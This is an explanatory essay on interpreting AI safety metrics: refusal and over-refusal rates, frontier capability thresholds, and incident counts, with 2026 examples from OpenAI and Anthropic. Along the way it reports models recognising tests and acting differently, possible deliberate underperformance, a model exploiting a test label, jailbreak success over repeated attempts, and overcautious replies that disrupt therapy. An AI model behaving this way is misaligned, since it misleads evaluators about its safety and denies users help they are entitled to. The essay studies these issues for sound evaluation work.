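Even with an honest score, people may want to ignore a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting thresholds in advance helps ensure that companies act on risk estimates and guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Some industries have very precise thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

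A fixed threshold is harder to apply to an AI model because a test may measure the danger only indirectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators can't watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam. They may struggle to tell from the exam whether the model has definitely reached the threshold. A fixed rule would also ignore anything the test wasn't designed to detect, such as the chatbot's promises of secrecy.

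Allowing judgment lets the company consider such evidence, but it can also give a team that wants to launch a way around the limit. The company could let anyone with a serious new concern stop a launch, but require approval from someone outside the product team to launch a model that missed its limit. Commercial pressure usually favors launching, so the exception that allows a launch needs the stricter check.

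Some industries combine the two approaches. In UK nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In schemes of this kind, operators whose risk falls between the two limits must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges criticism that this standard is vague and can lead to harmful caution. However, the standard applies only between the limits, where it is unclear whether the risk is acceptable.

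The launch manager could use a similar scheme. She would launch if the upper bound is 500 or lower, wait if the estimate is above 500, and use her judgment in between. If the clinicians had found 16 inadequate replies in 2,000, the estimate would be 400 a month and the upper bound about 560, so a larger test could easily change her decision. With 8,000 conversations and the same failure rate, the bound would fall to about 480 and she could launch. She should set the size of that second test, and rule out a third, before the first one begins. Otherwise the product team could keep asking for more conversations until the bound happened to fall below 500.

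## Refusal rates

A launch manager dropped the public refusal rate from her dashboard because she couldn't name a score that would persuade her to launch. The rate is more useful to an engineer, who can tell from it that last week's update broke something, or to a researcher, who can see which kinds of request a model still handles badly. Both need to know how the developer produced the number, because the same model can score very differently on different tests.

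### How developers produce the rate

A developer collects prompts that a model should decline, runs the model on them, has another program label each answer, and reports the share labeled acceptable.

The choice of prompts can distort a comparison between a new model and an old one. For one set of jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used attacker models that it had instructed to defeat its earlier models. Those earlier models do worse on the set, as OpenAI says one should expect. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. If the test keeps only the prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra couldn't do well on those just by learning a familiar attacker's habits, but the older models are still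 at a disadvantage.

The developer also has to choose which version of the product to test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its consumer site than when called directly, because the site adds safety instructions to each conversation. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on Astra without the outer safeguards, but kept the protections for teenagers on when it tested answers to users under 18. Either setup can be right, as long as the reader knows which one the developer used. OpenAI also misconfigured HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after releasing the card.

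A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, during simulated conversations that probe for bad behavior. In 43% of them, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Those conversations weren't refusal tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct a refusal rate, but a refusal rate could be too high if the model recognizes the test.

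OpenAI's main figure for Astra is a safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. If a user asks how to poison a neighbor's barking dog, the model can decline or explain how to complain about the noise, and both count as safe. This is a better target than refusal alone, but it measures only what the model avoided. OpenAI's evaluations hub describes a check called "not_unsafe," which an answer passes if it contains nothing unsafe, so a useless answer would also pass. The strictness of the grading matters too, since different methods can produce very different scores for the same answers.

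The last step is averaging, and adding a category can change the average even if the model hasn't changed. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs to its standard test when it evaluated that model. Suppose a model scores 99% in nine equally weighted categories and 79% in a new tenth one. Its average falls from 99% to 97%. An average also implies that the categories have something in common, which Stewart and colleagues found only partly true of HarmBench.

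### Why it needs the over-refusal rate

The over-refusal rate exposes a model that refuses everything, and it also helps a reader tell a better model from a more cautious one. In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that, of the models it compared, Claude Opus 5.5 helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or could serve either attackers or defenders, and refused malicious requests least often. Sonnet 5 is an improvement and Opus 5.5 a step back if they are judged only on malicious requests, but the results for both kinds of request suggest that the models may differ only in how cautious they are.

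OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and refused fewer harmless ones. To improve on both, a model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or at finding a safe way to answer, because making it more or less cautious can't achieve this alone.

Developers sometimes choose to over-refuse. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable than its predecessor, and accepted that its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, would block some harmless work. These classifiers block less harmless work than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's do. The decision is reasonable, and an over-refusal rate would inform it if Anthropic also stated how much harmless work it was willing to block.

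### Scores from 2026

Each row below compares two models on the same test.

| Model | What the test counts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.84% | Claude Opus 4.6: about 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmless responses to harmful requests, called directly | 94.67% | Claude Opus 5: 96.34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refusals of cyberattack jailbreaks | 91.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59% |
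| GPT-6.2 Astra, as updated before release | Refusals on SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, outer filters off | 100% | Early variant: rarely refused |

The Claude scores fell from 99.2% to 94.67% within a year, but Anthropic changed the test during that time, so the fall doesn't show that its models were becoming steadily less safe. OpenAI warns readers that its policies, graders and datasets also change, so they generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. Part of the Claude decline may still be real. In both Claude rows, the newer model did worse than the older one on the same test, and Opus 5.5, released in late September, also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. A customer who runs a school library can probably ignore this whole sequence of scores.

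The rows for OpenAI's models can't be compared with the rows for Claude because they come from different tests. Astra scored 91.5% on attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, while Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests.

Many ordinary tests are close to saturated. OpenAI's standard set had become "relatively saturated," so it introduced harder tests based on real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It has also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions, so a successor has almost no room to improve on that score.

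A saturated test can't reliably detect small changes in a model's failure rate. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with 1,000 prompts will show about two failures instead of one, which is indistinguishable from chance. A harder test makes differences between models measurable again, but its scores no longer describe normal use. OpenAI says the error rates on its harder set don't represent average traffic.

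### From a rate to a number of failures

To estimate how much harm a model allows, a developer also needs exposure, which here means how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that the model fails to refuse by their prevalence, the share of all real queries that belong to that category:

failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

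They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four results they print don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015 per query, but they print 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, but they print 0.0012. Here are all four, per million queries:

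| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures as printed | Failures recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

The corrected figures support the argument of Yu and colleagues, but they would change which category a developer addresses first. In the printed figures, violence causes nearly ten times as many failures as sexual content, so a team that wanted to prevent the most failures would start with violence. In the corrected figures, sexual content causes about six times as many failures as violence, even though the model refuses it more often. Halving the failure rate for sexual content would prevent about 4,500 failures per million queries, against about 770 for violence.

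The count still gives every failure equal weight. Self-harm has by far the fewest failures, but a team that considers one self-harm failure more than about 820 times as harmful as one sexual-content failure should rank self-harm first. Some people would make that judgment, particularly if most of the sexual content is fiction written for adults.

The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real queries as on test prompts in the same category. This is doubtful when the prompts come from a benchmark and the prevalence estimate comes from another company's users, and it is wrong for a test like OpenAI's harder set, whose designers chose conversations because models had failed on them. A developer that wants to multiply a failure rate by its traffic has to sample the prompts from that traffic.

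### Repeated attempts

An average over single prompts is also a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying. If a model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the model would have to fail on no more than about one attempt in 3,900.

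The same arithmetic puts Astra's improvement on cyberattack jailbreaks in perspective. At a refusal rate of 59%, an attacker would need between two and three attempts on average. At 91.5%, the attacker would need about 12. That is a real gain against a casual user who gives up after a refusal or two, but over 50 attempts the attacker would still succeed about 99% of the time. (OpenAI has other safeguards outside the model, so these figures don't describe attacks on the finished product.)

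Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and so will one who finds a working prompt online that may have taken someone else hundreds of attempts. But every failed attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so an attacker's fiftieth attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first.

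It is better to measure the effect of an attacker's persistence directly than to calculate it. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could read the model's replies and change their approach during a conversation. It counts the model as successful at a given number of attempts only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. A regulator worried about a determined criminal should ask for this result and the number of attempts instead of the average refusal rate.

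### When refusing does harm

So far, refusing a harmful request has counted as a success and refusing a harmless one as an inconvenience. In mental-health care, however, a cautious answer can itself do harm.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutically appropriate replies. They calmed patients mid-exercise, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis hotlines. They also refused to challenge distorted beliefs that mentioned self-harm, although the treatment required it.

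The researchers also gave the models exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a patient learns to question an unhelpful thought. When they made the scenarios more severe, one model's task completion fell from 92% to 71%. On a typical refusal test, backing away from a conversation about self-harm could easily count as the safe choice.

Language models graded the replies on how well they fit a treatment, not on whether a patient recovered. The study is therefore good evidence that cautious behavior can disrupt therapy, but weaker evidence of how much harm follows. It also concerns structured exercises, whereas someone who mentions suicide to a general chatbot may well need the hotline. A clinic choosing a model should test it on the treatment the clinic offers, and shouldn't count a high refusal rate in the model's favor.

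### How to score Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, outside testers had to decide whether to count answers from its fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback took over automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when it counted the fallback answers and 74.92% when it counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the model's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A customer who looked only at the overall score would not learn that the model was close to unusable for some scientific work.

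Other testers separated the answers by the model that produced them. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks with checkable outcomes, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. They had to search the logs to tell these tasks apart because Claude Code's answers didn't show when a switch had occurred.

None of these scores is easy to defend as the true one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without the classifiers describes a product the public can't use, and a test with them describes one that Anthropic can adjust at any time. Constantin reported that Anthropic did so in August, when it loosened the biology blocks. It is probably best to report how many questions the model answered itself, how many the fallback answered and how many got no answer, with the test date.

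Distinguishing handovers from refusals matters for safety as well as usefulness. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A tester who recorded each handover as a refusal would have missed all of them. paddo also describes a loss of performance that an over-refusal rate doesn't measure. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

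Some safeguards produce no refusal. If a model deliberately gives a worse answer, a grader looking for refusals will record that it helped. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models. Anthropic later apologized for making safeguards in Fable 5 invisible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards could be narrower and would allow a quick release with very few false positives.

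### The case for keeping refusal rates

Developers should still measure refusals. Once the prompts and the grader exist, running them on another version of the model takes little extra work, so engineers can test every candidate instead of only the one they plan to release. They can also compare old and new models under identical conditions, which is hard to do with user complaints or teams of human attackers.

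The refusal rate is most useful as a warning that a model has gotten worse. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the instructions it gives the model on its consumer site. Companies that call the model directly don't automatically get that kind of fix, so they should rerun the test on their own products. OpenAI similarly checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on the new model.

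A refusal test used as an alarm doesn't need to represent real traffic, and it can work even when it is nearly saturated. If the pass rate falls from 99.9% to 96%, an engineer can read the failures to look for the cause.

Replacing refusal rates with estimates of total failures also has drawbacks. Those estimates depend on traffic that only the developer can see, and they rise when a product becomes more popular even if the model hasn't changed. An outsider with the same prompts and grader can check a refusal rate, so developers should publish it alongside the estimate.

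### A refusal rate for a release decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace the model behind its chatbot with an update, and is mainly worried about illegal drugs. Each month its users send about 40,000 requests for harmful help with drugs and about 600,000 harmless drug questions, such as whether a painkiller is safe with alcohol. The company samples 2,000 of each from its own traffic. It runs both models exactly as users would get them, including fallback answers, and has people check the automatic grades.

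| | Current model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it helped with, out of 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 30 (1.5%) |
| Harmless questions it refused, out of 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 60 (3%) |
| Expected harmful answers a month | 1,200 | 600 |
| Expected needless refusals a month | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The update raises the refusal rate from 97% to 98.5%, a small but clear improvement on that metric. Each month, it prevents 600 harmful answers and causes 12,000 more needless refusals, or 20 for each harmful answer prevented. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how the company weighs harmful answers against needless refusals.

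Suppose the company had agreed in advance to release the update if the upper bound on harmful answers was at most 800 a month and the update added no more than 25 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The upper bound, calculated as for the teenage launch, is about 780, and the update meets both conditions. This rule wouldn't suit requests for help with biological weapons, where even one successful request could be too many. For those, the company could require that skilled attackers get no usable help within a fixed number of attempts.

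A drug charity applying the company's rule to the same two models might reach the opposite decision and keep the current one. If its users ask 100 harmless questions for every harmful request, and the models fail at the same rates, the update would cause about 133 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevents.

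## Capability scores and release decisions

The harm a model could do when it fails to refuse depends on its abilities, so developers also test for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Scores on these tests are more clearly connected to action than most safety metrics are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and how the company plans to respond when a model reaches them.

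### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI reasoned that a novice would struggle most with practical laboratory work, so it tests models on troubleshooting experiments. It gave each of four tests a threshold score based on how well experts do. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026:

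| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge of making biological threats | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded three of the thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The Critical level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests for that level. Unusually, an outsider can see which scores would have supported a different classification. But OpenAI calls the thresholds indicative, and doesn't say whether exceeding two of the four would have been enough.

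OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind starts with the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company also sets lower "alert thresholds," which should give a warning before a model reaches that level. When a model sets off an alert, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and Google plans a response. This may be stronger safeguards, or a new alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. Google also considers what other companies' public models can do, and acknowledges that its assessments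 often involve "some level of subjective analysis." It is less clear who makes these assessments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the section on governance thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgment.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes each threshold in words, including the one for new biological and chemical weapons, and staff have to argue from whatever evidence they have. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

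Anthropic has also weakened the link between crossing a threshold and pausing development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to those measures only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but readers can no longer infer from a crossed threshold that Anthropic will pause until it meets the stricter standard.

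### Ruling danger out

A test can rule out danger if every dangerous model would do well on it. A model that can't find the mistake in a published lab protocol probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, so a low score is reassuring. A high score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes other skills too.

Some tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into an up-to-date web browser without help clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or another week.

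Even on a test that every dangerous model should pass, a low score can rule out danger only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on ability, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more. A low score is also weaker evidence if the model can deliberately underperform.

A saturated test cannot rule out danger, because no new model gets the low score that would be reassuring. Saturation led OpenAI to retire two tests it used to assess whether models had High capability in cybersecurity, and the company is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table for the same reason. A developer whose test is saturated has to find a harder one or assume that the danger is present.

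A harder test also needs a new threshold, and there may be little to base one on. OpenAI introduced three of its four Critical biology tests with the Astra release. It says setting their thresholds was difficult, and that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI acted on Astra's cybersecurity results as soon as it could no longer rule danger out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company explained that recent tests and expert assessments had left open the possibility that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting before there is proof makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a few weeks' delay.

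A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that use them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra protections against attack. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

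Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws.

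OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra real targets in a laboratory. They provided a goal, the source code and common research tools, then supervised the model for safety without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have.

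Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had to use judgment to classify Astra as "Critical" based on these results. It doesn't say how many systems count as "many," and it describes only two expert trials in detail. The experts told Astra to move on to the official browser, which a strict reader might have called human intervention. OpenAI's summary is that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step," which is a looser condition. The card discusses no threshold scores for the cybersecurity benchmarks, so a reader can't tell whether Astra would still have been Critical if it had failed the browser trial. I would be more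 troubled by this vagueness if OpenAI had used it to avoid the stricter classification.

Because of the classification, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them and required new versions to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. It also trained Astra to refuse more cyberattack requests and added monitors that can stop the model if it takes unauthorized actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

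OpenAI then had to decide whether these safeguards were good enough for a public release. It published many results about them, but no score that would have stopped the launch. Its leadership relied on a longer internal report, which OpenAI kept private partly because the details could help attackers. The capability tests therefore help explain why Astra needed stronger safeguards, but not why OpenAI considered these safeguards sufficient.

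### Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research

Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

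OpenAI treated its uncertainty about Astra as a reason to tighten security, then looked for direct evidence of danger. Anthropic classified Opus 4.6 as below the threshold but did much of the work that crossing it would have required. Both responses are defensible. Anthropic's also made the classification less important, because placing the model above the threshold would probably have changed little.

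Anthropic has since rewritten this threshold several times. As of July, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if a year's progress is normally equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much (nine times nine).

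Even with that arithmetic, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." In July, it clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. No test of a single model could show whether this part of the threshold had been met, since the evidence has to come from the pace of progress over time.

### Before and after safeguards

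The test of hands-on knowledge has 60 questions, and Astra refused many of them. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, when OpenAI marked the refusals as wrong, and 90% when OpenAI marked them as correct. With refusals marked as correct, Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds instead of two.

The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get from the model. The higher score is an upper limit on the model's knowledge, so it is the better guide to whether the model needs safeguards. A developer who used the lower score for that decision would be treating the model's refusals as evidence that it doesn't need safeguards. The developer might then relax the safeguards even though they were the only reason the score was low.

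OpenAI's adjustment is deliberately cautious, because Astra might have gotten some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. On this test, its method would give Astra 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%, which is still above the threshold.

Another option is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for some of its Critical biology tests, but that version isn't always the most capable. On one protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, and both were below the threshold of 0.60.

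The person using the result should decide which version to test. A security team needs the model's score without safeguards, because someone who stole the model could try to remove them. A regulator concerned about ordinary criminals needs to know what they could get from the finished product. The cybersecurity scores that OpenAI published on September 1 don't show this, because they measure Astra with the access given to approved security professionals.

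### General indices and stated standards

Developers and journalists also compare models on general indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number. An index can hide differences that matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on an index from Epoch AI, a research group, but three points behind on software engineering.

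Models with similar scores on the index can differ more on real work. Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

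*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of this study, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks took more effort to grade than most benchmarks, but they required models to gather context and use tools, as Epoch AI's employees do.

The employee standard makes the results useful for a decision. A manager who will hand over a task only if a model does it as well as an employee can see that none of these models is ready. The manager couldn't learn that from an index score or the 65% average, because a project plan that meets most of the criteria might need an hour of editing or a new approach.

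A general index can still help a developer decide when to test more thoroughly. Google uses general benchmarks to check whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need another full assessment. Epoch AI's tasks are more relevant than an index to Anthropic's question of whether models could replace its research staff, though the tasks come from a different organization. A model that fails them could still meet the other part of Anthropic's threshold by speeding up research a great deal without reaching an employee's standard.

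### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

No published score appears to have prompted Anthropic's biggest safety decisions of late 2026. On November 30, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

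Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

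Published results may have contributed to the concern about alignment. For example, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognize tests more often than the previous version did. But the explanation for the delay includes no test result and no score that would allow training to begin. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic will start training in January because its security is good enough or because six weeks have passed.

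This also makes the company's motives harder to judge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from people working on AI safety. A skeptic could say that Anthropic was responding to them, and the company could reply more easily if it had published a standard beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) in September about earlier slowdowns, saying he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

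Anthropic can't publish every weakness in its security without helping thieves, but it could name the standard it wants to reach and let an outside auditor confirm when it gets there. Its policy already refers to security levels defined by RAND, a research organization, so it wouldn't have to invent a standard.

### Judgment from many weak signals

Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason not to rely on a single threshold. If a developer has five tests, each right about a model 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five share the same flaw, such as questions that leaked into the training data, the majority may be no better than one test.

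Each source of OpenAI's evidence on Astra had a different weakness. ExploitBench may have rewarded memorization, its newer version covered only 20 vulnerabilities, and the expert trials involved few targets. A rule based on any one source could easily have produced the wrong rating. If OpenAI had required a model to solve one of Irregular's seven hardest challenges to be rated Critical, Astra would have stayed below that level even though it had broken into a current browser.

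People can also notice when a test stops working. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, but was not told that there was only one. OpenAI retired the test after its staff read the records and saw that some versions of the model had inferred this from a label containing the phrase "single_true." The test had a threshold of 30%, and a company that looked only at the score would have kept using it.

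A developer's judgment is easier to trust when the developer has said beforehand what would change it. On August 7, OpenAI could have announced which expert trial results would keep Astra below Critical. It had 25 days to run the trials before announcing its decision, and readers could then have compared the results with those criteria.

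## Incident counts and operating data

Once people are using a system, its developer can count what goes wrong. These counts can mislead, even though they record real events and so can seem more solid than test scores. Reports can rise while a system gets safer, and a dangerous system can go a long time without producing any.

### What makes up a count

The number of incidents that reach a developer or a newspaper is the product of three other numbers:

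reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected and reported

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million sessions in its first year, and two in every million lead to one kind of incident. In the second year, the number of sessions triples, engineers halve the incident rate, and a new "report" button doubles the share of incidents that the company hears about.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
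| Sessions | 100 million | 300 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |

A journalist could write that reports had tripled and the company could reply that the rate had halved, and both would be correct. An engineer deciding whether to keep the new version needs the rate, while a charity planning help for victims needs the number of incidents, which rose by half. The total of 60 reports is mainly useful for deciding how many people to hire to read them.

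Companies usually know their exposure but not what share of incidents they hear about. Reading random sessions won't help when incidents are rare. At one incident per million sessions, reviewers would have to read about a million to find one. Planting imitation incidents in the logs takes less work. If staff plant 200 and the company's monitor flags 170, it catches about 85% of incidents like those. If it also flagged 60 real incidents, that would suggest about 71 in total. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones.

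Anthropic's figure for misbehavior inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, is similarly limited because it includes only what the monitors caught. Since it is a rate, growth in use doesn't distort it.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A record with no incidents can be consistent with a fairly high incident rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on p. This is known as the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without an incident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 incidents.

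The launch manager wrote on her form that she would consider launching only if clinicians found no reply that encouraged self-harm. If they found none in 2,000 test conversations, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.15%, or 75 such replies in 50,000 conversations a month. If she can't accept 75, she needs a larger test or another safeguard, such as a counselor who reviews these conversations as they happen.

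The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people report only one in ten, a company with no reports from 10,000 sessions can rule out only incident rates above about 30 in 10,000. The launch manager should be especially wary of a month without complaints, because a teenager who gets a bad reply in a crisis may never tell the company.

### Public incident databases

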